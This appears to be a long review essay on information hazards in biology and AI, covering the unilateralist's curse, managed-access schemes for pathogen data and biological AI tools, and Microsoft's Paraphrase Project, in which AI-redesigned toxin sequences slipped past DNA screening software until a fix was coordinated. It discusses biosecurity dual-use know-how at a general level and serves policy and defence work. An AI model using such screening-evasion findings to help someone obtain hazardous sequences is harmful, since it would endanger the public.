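The synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, is a more recent case. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) accepts that the assembled virus was physically harmless and that synthetic biologists already knew it could be made. But most other people would not have made the connection to dangerous viruses until news articles explained it. Esvelt also mentions public web pages that conveniently summarise worse hazards, which he deliberately doesn't cite. In his view,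 each extra citation does a little harm, and together they make dangerous details easy for anyone to find.

One common defence of such experiments is that they prove a danger is real. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* rejects this because the same reasoning would let scientists create any number of new pandemic risks to show that the risks exist. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in DNA screening software to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard, which usually means keeping the work on a computer.

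AI researchers face the same difficulty when they publish tests of what models can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that chatbots let people with little training match or beat experts on some computer-based biology tasks, and calls this finding a potential attention hazard. The researchers published it anyway, arguing that hiding it would leave governments and biosecurity specialists unprepared. Other researchers publish less. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 tests for AI agents, was released with two public example tests and restricted access to the full set.

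Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a heated public dispute over whether a paper should have been published publicises the paper and lets attackers learn which methods experts fear. Withholding therefore works best when it is done early and quietly, but outsiders then can't object because they don't know about the decision.

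### Harmless-looking pieces

Many dangerous projects require several pieces of information, which Lewis and colleagues compare to the pieces of a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing. The hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous, because disclosing it saves an attacker the most work. That piece may be practical knowledge of how to carry out a technique rather than an experimental result.

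Esvelt thinks this has already happened with viruses. Several separate advances, none of them obviously threatening, combined to put many viruses within reach of skilled individuals. A reviewer might reasonably have approved any one of the papers describing them on its own.

AI agents can break a research goal into steps, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes, so they could make the problem worse by finding and combining methods scattered across several fields. A specialist might need weeks to collect these methods, and a novice might not know they exist. If an agent can collect them, public information that was hard to use becomes easier to use, even if nobody publishes anything new.

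This would also weaken two protections that Lewis and colleagues hoped to rely on. They suggested that scientists could sometimes write in jargon that only professionals understand. Like the 1982 panel, they also counted on papers to leave out practical know-how. They warned that both protections might fail as science became more accessible, and a chatbot can already explain jargon to anyone who asks.

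The puzzle argument is harder to turn into a policy than the others. If almost any paper might supply a missing piece, there is reason to restrict a great deal of ordinary biology, which none of these authors wants. Lewis and colleagues admit that no bright line separates safe information from dangerous information. They advise asking how much a new piece adds to what is already widely available, which is close to the marginal-risk test that advocates of open models use. The two sides may disagree less about the test than about how much AI has changed what counts as available.

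### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups may hold the same hazardous result, and any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes publication too likely even if everyone involved means well.

Suppose that ten groups hold the same result and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty groups, it would be about 88%. This can happen even if no group is reckless, because the result becomes public if only the most optimistic group publishes it.

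In the general version, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N groups estimates V with a random error and acts if its estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one group wrongly gets a positive estimate, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the harm equals the standard deviation of the errors, a single group wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

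The figure of 65% depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. Biologists who trained in the same departments and read the same papers may well make the same mistake. If all ten always judged alike, the chance of publication would stay at 10%. The calculation also assumes that publication is harmful. If it is beneficial, it helps to have many groups able to publish, since one of them will probably do it even if the others are too timid.

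The rule that Bostrom and colleagues draw from the model is called the principle of conformity. People in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They propose three ways of doing so:

- The groups can share their evidence and reasoning, although in biology this may spread the very information at issue.
- Each group can ask what it would conclude if it knew that it was the most optimistic of them all, and act only if publication still looked worthwhile.
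- Each group can keep its own opinion but defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If a real vote is impossible, it can try to predict how one would go.

If the ten groups in the example voted, and each independently had a 10% chance of making the same mistake, six or more would make it only about once in 7,000 votes. Scientists have sometimes accepted collective limits. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks together, and the pause held until a conference the following year produced guidelines.

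The obvious objection is that lone dissenters have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that scholars used to be too deferential, so some rashness was a useful correction, whereas modern science rewards people for being original and first. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view. The model can't settle this dispute because it includes no estimate of how often the lone dissenter is right.

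The curse is likely to matter more for biological AI models than for the leading chatbots, because more groups are involved. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Scientific publishing has a similar weakness. Preprint servers host papers that journals have not yet reviewed, and Smith and Sandbrink know of at least one paper that appeared on one server after another had declined it because of public health concerns.

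Smith and Sandbrink suggest that if one preprint server flags a paper, the others should refuse to post it until experts have reviewed it. Esvelt goes further and wants leading journals to reject any paper that another journal has rejected because of catastrophic risk. These rules would shift power from the least cautious editor to the most cautious one. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since any member of a group can block something good. If ten journals each had a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful paper too dangerous, they would block it about 65% of the time. Smith and Sandbrink's proposal is milder because a flag leads to a review rather than a ban.

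### Review before the experiment

If publication can't be undone and suppressing information late attracts attention, the best time to decide whether to withhold it may be before it exists. Esvelt, Lewis and colleagues, and Smith and Sandbrink all reach this conclusion. Esvelt proposes that independent experts review certain plans in confidence, starting with plans to construct viruses that can infect mammals. He says that if other experts had known about the horsepox project in advance, they could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits.

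Smith and Sandbrink propose adding the check to preregistration, a practice that advocates of open science already favour. Researchers who preregister a study file a plan before starting it, mainly so that they can't quietly change their aims after seeing the results. The same form could include questions about misuse, and journals that review plans in advance could send the risky ones to a biosecurity expert. However, dangerous discoveries often come from exploratory work, which is hard to describe beforehand. Few countries are ready to run such checks in any case. Smith and Sandbrink cite an index that found adequate oversight of potentially dual-use work on especially dangerous pathogens in only 1% of countries.

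Some proponents of withholding prefer controlled access to complete secrecy for results that already exist. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records. The operators of a British database of general practice records, for instance, screen applicants and review their plans before granting access. The code for analysing such data can still be public.

### Doubts among biosecurity experts

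Some people who work on these risks think their field is too secretive. *Anonymous answers*, compiled by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, collects the views of eleven biosecurity experts from government, foundations and research. The group is too small to show which opinion is more common, but anonymity let them be frank about their colleagues.

One expert had trouble even finding out what problem the field was trying to solve, because people would not describe it. This expert doubts that a few people with similar backgrounds, talking in private, will find good solutions, and thinks unexplained warnings invite ridicule. Another expert says excessive caution currently causes bigger problems than carelessness, and that a few people have used worries about information hazards to gain a great deal of influence. This expert thinks they don't deserve that much trust, because they make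 too many mistakes on subjects where outsiders can check them.

A third expert disputes the argument about attention. Stories about one person building a doomsday virus in a garage are exciting, the expert argues, but a real attempt would be slow and expensive and would probably end in arrest, so an honest account of the obstacles would put attackers off. If that is right, some warnings from advocates of withholding, including Esvelt's, may inspire attackers more than a frank technical discussion would. The expert also complains that the government does not give the people who check DNA orders all the sequences it considers dangerous.

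The botulinum case described by Lewis and colleagues is evidence against withholding. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known treatment. This limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment, and it delayed the discovery of errors in the original report. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

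The more cautious experts reply that a scientist can tell the people who need to know without telling everyone. One would give national security officials the details, give other biosecurity specialists a more general account, and perhaps not mention misuse to the public at all. Another asks whether the listener can act on the information and keep it private. A third is annoyed by colleagues who respond to an alarming paper by writing another that explains exactly how to misuse it. Lewis and colleagues make the same point more formally, recommending whatever form of disclosure most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

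Targeted disclosure would address the complaint about DNA screening, since those companies could receive the sequences in confidence. It might also have exposed the botulinum error sooner. It would help less in the horsepox case, where an expert needed political action and decided that this required publicity. Insiders would also still choose whom to tell, so it does little for those who distrust them. Smith and Sandbrink see a related danger in science, where researchers with sloppy or invented data could claim a security risk to avoid showing it. They want reviewers to check such claims, but acknowledge that someone would have to find and pay qualified people.

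## The case for restricting a narrow set of data, tools and methods

Smith and Sandbrink would open up most biological research and control access to the rest. Lynda Stuart would leave science open unless a model crossed a set level of danger. Their worries differ, but their positions are fairly close. Several groups have since worked out this middle position in detail, and they would keep most biology public and restrict the few most hazardous items to vetted people.

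Biologists already manage access to some data for other reasons. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) mentions GISAID, a database of virus genomes whose users register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Managed access for biosecurity would extend this practice to material that could help someone misuse AI. Checks could take place when a developer wants data to train a model, when someone asks to use the finished model, or when a researcher publishes a paper.

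### Controlling the data

Anyone with some skill can now get code and rent computing power, but good data on pathogens still take money and expertise to produce. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that data may be among the best places to intervene. Its proposal grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*). More than 100 researchers from that meeting endorsed controls on data.

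The scheme works backwards from what a model should not be able to do. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of its designers, had already published a list of "capabilities of concern" with other researchers in 2025. The list concentrates on capabilities that would help someone make agents that spread among people, animals or plants, such as the ability to predict or generate more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen. Decades of argument about dual-use research had produced similar lists.

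Bloomfield and colleagues then sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much the data would be expected to help a model gain such a capability.

| Level | What it covers, in general terms | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Everyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users who go through managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
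| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with an accredited identity | The same, plus physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular use | The same, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the known natural strains | Users who pass screening beforehand | The same, with the closest monitoring |

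The BDL names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems don't correspond. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the designers want to protect only a "narrow band" of data. That describes the top levels well, but BDL-1 is much broader. It could cover new genetic sequences from most of virology, though its checks are fairly light.

At the top two levels, researchers would work in what Bloomfield and colleagues call a trusted research environment. The data stay on a secure computer system, and approved researchers send in code to run on the data. The system has no inbound internet connection and releases only results that have passed a check. For biology, a human checker might look for dangerous sequences or laboratory instructions as well as breaches of privacy. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside,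 which would rule out the open release that many academic groups are used to.

Health researchers in England and the United States already use such systems for patient records, but not for large AI training runs, which would need special computing clusters or a deal with a big cloud company. Some other safeguards are also unproven. Bloomfield and colleagues say that hiding sensitive data from a researcher throughout a project "may be very difficult or impossible", and that hidden marks in genetic data are hard to preserve once people edit the data. A simpler safeguard is software that raises an alert when a user combines datasets in an unusual way, which might help with the puzzle problem, in which harmless-looking pieces add up to something dangerous.

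Most of the evidence that training data matter comes from models whose developers left some out. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses after its developers removed viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on predictions about human viruses for a similar reason, and a version trained on such viruses did better. These results suggest that one developer's filter may not last if the data stay public, which is a reason to control the data themselves.

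The scheme rests on two assumptions that its designers admit they have not tested. One is that a model mostly learns what its data directly describe. The other is that the most dangerous data are functional data, meaning records of what a virus or one of its parts does in an experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues expect functional data to matter most because living cells are too complicated for anyone to work out a virus's behaviour from its genes alone. But they point out that several models already predict how well viruses replicate and survive from genetic sequences alone. If larger models do this well, the strictest controls would cover the wrong data, and the levels would need revising. The group calls its levels "a set of hypotheses" and suggests testing them by training models with and without particular datasets.

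Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The rules would cover only new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would assign the project a level, and a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. The restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

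Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little to local judgement. They criticise existing American policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase, but they expect the Board to replace it with specific virus families, traits and quantities of data. That is probably the hardest part of the work, and it has not been done yet.

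### Controlling the tools

Carter and Butchello, writing for NTI, consider how to handle biological AI models once they are built. They interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and proposed four levels of risk. What a user must show to get access depends on the risk level and on whether the user wants to download the model or only use it on the developer's computers.

| Risk level | Example of a model | To download it | To use it on the developer's computers |
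|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from many kinds of proteins or genomes, but nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learns from dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data to confirm its predictions | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

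At every level above the lowest, remote use is one step easier to get than a download. A developer who hosts a model can see who is using it, flag unusual requests and keep its safeguards switched on, but loses that control once someone downloads the weights. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that basic checks on remote users could also keep out chatbots and other automated traffic, which matters more now that AI agents can operate biological tools.

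The checks on applicants also get stricter with each level. For a level 2 download, a developer might confirm an email address and an affiliation. For level 3, the developer might call the applicant or look at a government identity document, and check for publications or some other link to science. For level 4, the developer would also ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant, or contact a colleague who knows about it. DNA companies often go further for their riskiest orders, because they ship a physical product.

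Deciding which level a model belongs to is harder. The framework lists ways in which eight types of tool could be misused, and three features that should raise a model's level:

- It learned from new experimental data that others don't have.
- It can produce working designs unlike anything in nature.
- It works across many kinds of organism.

A proper assessment would also consider who might attack and what else they would need. Most academic developers have nobody who can do that. The organisations interviewed for the framework mostly made such decisions case by case, with little guidance. One national laboratory had built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, and said it would have struggled to decide how to control access if its government sponsor hadn't told it to restrict the model. The laboratory now runs scenarios for federal agencies and briefs them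 on the results. Few journals will publish work based on a model restricted in this way.

Carter and Butchello argue that restriction can sometimes widen access. A model whose code and weights are public is of little use to a biologist who can't program or lacks the computers to run it. A hosted version with a simple interface may reach more people. This argument only partly answers the scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3, because they also wanted to inspect the model. Google DeepMind has since moved towards tiered access, in which people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights and everyone else uses the server. The makers of ESM3 offer their model through a server and have openly released a smaller version for academic research. Carter and Butchello note that commercial interests often influence such decisions, so neither case shows what a developer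 would do for biosecurity alone.

Developers of general chatbots adopted a similar approach in 2026, when Anthropic offered vetted access to Mythos and OpenAI did the same for GPT-Rosalind-6. Both companies keep the weights, so these programmes belong in the right-hand column of the table. They address a problem that the data levels mostly don't address. Pannu told Axios that her group is concerned about specialised biological models rather than the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. However, a virologist who wants help planning an experiment is more likely to encounter a chatbot's refusals than a restricted dataset.

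Vetting people has an advantage over filtering requests if nobody can tell from a request what it is for. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that keyword filters and checks on a model's output suit biology badly because scientists still can't reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes a three-tier system modelled on the know-your-customer rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. The weakness of vetting is that a legitimate scientist with bad intentions can pass it. Aum Shinrikyo's virologist, Seiichi Endo, might have passed some of these checks. If the model is hosted, the developer has a second chance to notice misuse by someone who passed the vetting.

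Much of this is still a plan. NTI called for written frameworks for both tools and new data in an earlier report, Carter and Wheeler's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*. A month after publishing the framework for tools, NTI said it would next define the risk tiers more clearly and build a platform with partners to show how managed access could work.

### Controlling what a paper reveals

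Microsoft's Paraphrase Project is the best-developed example of the middle position. It began with a discovery that the researchers were not sure they should publish. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. The redesigned versions had different sequences but were meant to keep the same structure, as a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran thousands of them through their screening software. Ticong (2025), in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that up to 100% of them got through.

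Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, advised Horvitz at the workshop that he probably didn't want to distribute the paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The team agreed and borrowed a procedure from computer security, where people who find an unknown flaw often keep it quiet until there is a fix. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and government officials to test and improve the software.

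Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening programs at RTX BBN Technologies, asked early on how dangerous the information was and who could safely have it. According to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told. Telling these people gave away little, while telling others might have given away more.

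In about July 2024, the team explained the flaw and the fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. Its chair, James Diggans of Twist, recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that members were grateful to hear about the problem and the solution together. The companies had about five months to update their software before a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, publicly disclosed in December that some screening tools had not reliably caught redesigned sequences.

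### What the fix achieved

The full paper, published in *Science* in October 2025, covered far more than ricin. The team produced about 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins (62 toxins and ten viral proteins). The original software caught nearly all of the natural proteins but missed many redesigned ones. Its performance varied by company, and Wittmann told the podcast that some tools flagged hardly any of the versions that looked most likely to work. After the fix, the tools missed about 3%, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

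These rates measure how well the software recognised suspicious designs, not whether any of the designs would have been dangerous. Microsoft's team worked entirely on computers. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, said in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that making the proteins would be a valuable check but might conflict with the treaties against biological weapons.

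Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, avoided this problem by testing redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory. Redesigned proteins with the right predicted structure did not necessarily still work. The researchers concluded that the AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it kept its activity and escaped screening. They also found that checking the designs took a lot of time, skill and money, and an attacker would presumably need much of the same. The original gap was therefore real but probably less dangerous than a miss rate of 100% suggests.

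A revised abstract of the same paper limits that reassuring conclusion to design tools in common use in early 2024. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, giving the fixed software only short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools did well without any changes. One of the others missed too many hazardous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues expect this type of software to become less effective as design tools improve. They want replacements that can predict what a sequence does, but none is ready to use.

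### Releasing the details case by case

The team still had to decide how much of its method to publish, and the experts it consulted disagreed. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a nonprofit that works to prevent the misuse of biotechnology, recalled on the Microsoft Research podcast that some wanted the information never to be shared because the consequences could be so severe, while others said that nobody could build defences without it. The Tech reports that *Science* turned down the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The rejection didn't surprise Horvitz, because the team was trying to stop some people from reproducing the work.

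The solution was to publish the paper and entrust the sensitive material to IBBIS. For each item, the team asked whether making it public would help an attacker more than existing open tools did, which is the marginal-risk test that supporters of open models favour. They judged that three kinds of material would. In increasing order of sensitivity, these were the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had caught, and the code that connects the steps of the process.

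A researcher who wants any of this tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The arrangement allows material to be declassified if the risk falls, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement indefinitely. Alexanian said IBBIS meant to look for reasons to turn people down rather than make everyone prove their worth. Rejected applicants get a list of the reasons and can dispute them.

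Microsoft Research believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to deal with an information hazard. Valda Vinson, one of the editors who accepted it, had conceded that journals lacked a good general solution. The arrangement also made the paper more open than it would otherwise have been. Alexanian said the published version restored much of the information the preprint had left out. Protein designers who had signed the 2024 statement on responsible development had told her that even the preprint's data made it more convincing than earlier warnings, many of which included little data for fear of creating a hazard. Wittmann and colleagues used IBBIS again for the data from their 2026 study.

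The project had several advantages. Few people needed to know, the companies wanted to cooperate, the fix was a software update, and Microsoft could afford the endowment. A university group that discovers something worrying about a virus might have none of these advantages, though it could still use IBBIS to hold the data.

### Would the restrictions leak?

People who favour withholding may think schemes like these come too late or let too much through. Casadevall praised the Paraphrase Project but asked about the vulnerabilities nobody has found yet. David Relman of Stanford, also in WBHM's report, compared AI in biology to an accelerating freight train and wondered how anyone could get ahead of it. Diggans's answer is to run a similar test every six months. He also thinks the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero", because Twist had referred fewer than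 five orders to law enforcement in ten years. That figure is somewhat reassuring, but it can't include orders that Twist's software missed.

A vetted user could also pass on a model or dataset. Carter and Butchello suggest that licences at the upper two levels forbid this, and that users sign them rather than click to accept. A licence would not stop someone who meant harm, so they also suggest letting users work with the weights on a protected system that blocks downloads. Bloomfield and colleagues rely on their secure research environments for the same purpose.

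AI agents that can rebuild models from published papers are a newer problem. If the code and training data are public, a competent group with enough computing power can make its own copy of a restricted model. Restricting tools then depends on restricting data. The blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the two schemes as complementary layers for a similar reason, since one governs who can use a model and the other governs what it can learn from. But the data levels cover only new data, so neither scheme would cover a model that can be built well enough from existing public data.

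A further difficulty is that data published in one country are available everywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They expect agreement to be difficult but possible, because no country gains from the spread of these capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for international rules on sharing data. But countries in that project agreed to release data, which is easier than agreeing to withhold them.

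### Would they shut scientists out?

Supporters of openness object that checks on users burden even those who pass. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, argues that NTI overlooked the effect on researchers' careers. It says that such committees took years to persuade to give credit for open-source software, and that most would give little for a "managed access release". Hosting a model also costs money long after the grant has ended. Academic laboratories build many of the newest biological models, and the paper expresses doubt that they will widely adopt the framework.

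Carter and Butchello anticipate the objection about cost and ask funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms that would check users for many laboratories. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a secure research environment that small laboratories could use. Neither proposal does much to help young scientists seeking promotion, although a journal that accepted managed access, as *Science* did, would at least let them publish.

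Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello consulted worried about researchers at new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person rather than a program to make the decisions. Scientists abroad might distrust a platform run by the American government. Another interviewee said that some scientists may be afraid to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. The framework recommends flexible criteria, which help unusual applicants but make it harder to treat everyone alike, so Bloomfield and colleagues prefer firm rules.

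The US National Institutes of Health restrict access to patients' genetic data to protect privacy. Their committees can take months to decide who may see the data, and scientists have complained that some refusals seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. To avoid the same problems, Bloomfield and colleagues would guarantee a quick decision and let a neutral body hear appeals.

They also argue that controlling a little data could make it safer to open everything else. If the data someone would need to make a model dangerous were secure, developers would have less reason to keep the model closed. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) presents managed access as a way to get more use out of data, because much of the data American biologists produce sits in separate, incompatible collections. Beal told The Tech that his biggest worry was "people overreacting and trying to shut everything down",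 which he hopes to prevent by fixing problems such as the one in DNA screening.

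## Does disclosure strengthen defence in biology as it does in software?

Microsoft's team took its procedure from computer security, where a private warning is followed by publication. This procedure rests on the assumption that disclosing a weakness helps the people who can repair it more than the people who could exploit it, which is usually true of software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) works out the conditions under which the same would hold in other fields.

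AI researchers had already applied disclosure rules from software security to their own work. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics made the same comparison. Richard Socher of Salesforce released a similar model in full, arguing that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped to replicate GPT-2 as a master's student, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that fake news may have no equivalent of the patch that fixes a software flaw.

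### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publication adds little danger if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might make the discovery themselves or learn it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe don't count the possibility that another research group will soon publish the same thing, though researchers often cite it. If every group reasoned that way, they would publish everything, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. Their position conflicts with the marginal-risk test because they also reject the excuse that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature.

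To misuse published research, attackers must find it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further knowledge. Information about a defence can also help an attacker, since a description of a detector may show how to avoid it.

The people who gain most from publication are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". It is wider for some kinds of knowledge than for others. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could make a discovery, nearly every other expert would gain from reading about it. If someone publishes finished attack code, amateurs can use it too. A single AI paper can help several groups, because the central idea is most useful to strong researchers,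 the code to weaker ones, and the trained weights to people who can't afford the computing.

The 30,000 people who, by Esvelt's estimate, could make a virus from its genome but don't know which virus to make are in this band. Chatbots might extend the band to less skilled people, though uplift trials are needed to measure how far.

Defenders may already know about a weakness before it is disclosed. A warning is redundant if there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, but valuable if there are many hidden ones. Publication can get more people looking for a solution, but this helps only if they can find one. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is superficial or fundamental, whether defenders can detect an attack in time to stop or deter it, and whether a successful attack would overwhelm any defence.

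A solution then has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but physical things are slower to change. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to replace the system. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, though publishing such findings was normal in his own field, computer security.

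Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the ordinary benefits of science, such as better medicine and economic growth. A result that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing for those benefits. They also offer no measurements. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

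### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose that some threat causes an expected loss of 100 units a year. Disclosure helps attackers, which multiplies the loss by m. It also prompts a defence that removes a share f of the larger loss. The new loss is:

100 × m × (1 − f)

If disclosure makes attacks m times as damaging, it reduces the overall loss only when defence removes more than 1 − 1/m of the increased loss. For example, if attacks become one and a half times as damaging (m = 1.5), defence has to remove more than a third of the loss.

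| Invented case, with m = 1.5 | Share removed (f) | Loss before disclosure | Loss after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software patch that most users install | 90% | 100 | 15 |
| A medical countermeasure that reaches few people | 20% | 100 | 120 |

If attackers mostly have the knowledge already, m is close to 1 and a weak defence is enough. The defence needs to remove about 9% of the loss at m = 1.1, but more than 90% at m = 10. A good defence can still fall short if it reaches too few people. A vaccine that prevents 80% of the harm among those who get it, but reaches only a quarter of the people at risk, removes 20% overall. Only the extra defence that disclosure brings about counts towards f, so a vaccine that scientists would have developed anyway adds nothing to it.

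The table also assumes that the defence is ready immediately. If it instead arrives a month after disclosure and removes 90% of the loss from then on, the first year's loss is about 26. If it takes nine months, the first year's loss is about 116, which is worse than the loss without disclosure.

A private warning lets defenders prepare the same defence before anyone else hears of the problem. The first year's loss then falls to about 22 if the fix takes one month and about 79 if it takes nine. Warning defenders first therefore matters much more when the fix is slow. But it works only if defenders can act without publicity and the problem stays secret for nine months.

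Nobody knows m or f very precisely for a real pathogen, and an average doesn't distinguish many small losses from one catastrophe. The calculation still helps show where two people disagree. For example, one may think that attackers already know something, while the other doubts that any defence would arrive in time.

### Four kinds of dangerous knowledge

The same factors give different answers for software, nuclear weapons, chemicals and pathogens.

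| | Software flaws | Nuclear design | Toxic chemicals | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often, because other people find the same flaws | Some states would, but small groups would struggle | Yes for known weapons, less certainly for new ones | Sometimes, though few may know which agents are most dangerous |
| What else do they need? | Often only a computer | Rare materials and heavy industry | Ingredients, equipment and chemical skill | Equipment and laboratory skill, after which the agent can copy itself |
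| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch | No adequate one | Partly, through treatment, protective equipment and control of ingredients | For some agents, but not all |
| How fast can it spread? | Days to months | There is little to spread | Slowly, but the harm stays fairly local | Months to years, while the disease spreads too |
| Who usually gains more from full disclosure? | Defenders, if they hear first | Attackers | It depends on the detail | Attackers, unless a defence is close |

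Software has the most developed disclosure procedure, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual interval as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the patch if one is ready sooner. The deadline gives the maker a reason to repair the flaw quickly, and users have time to update before the flaw becomes public.

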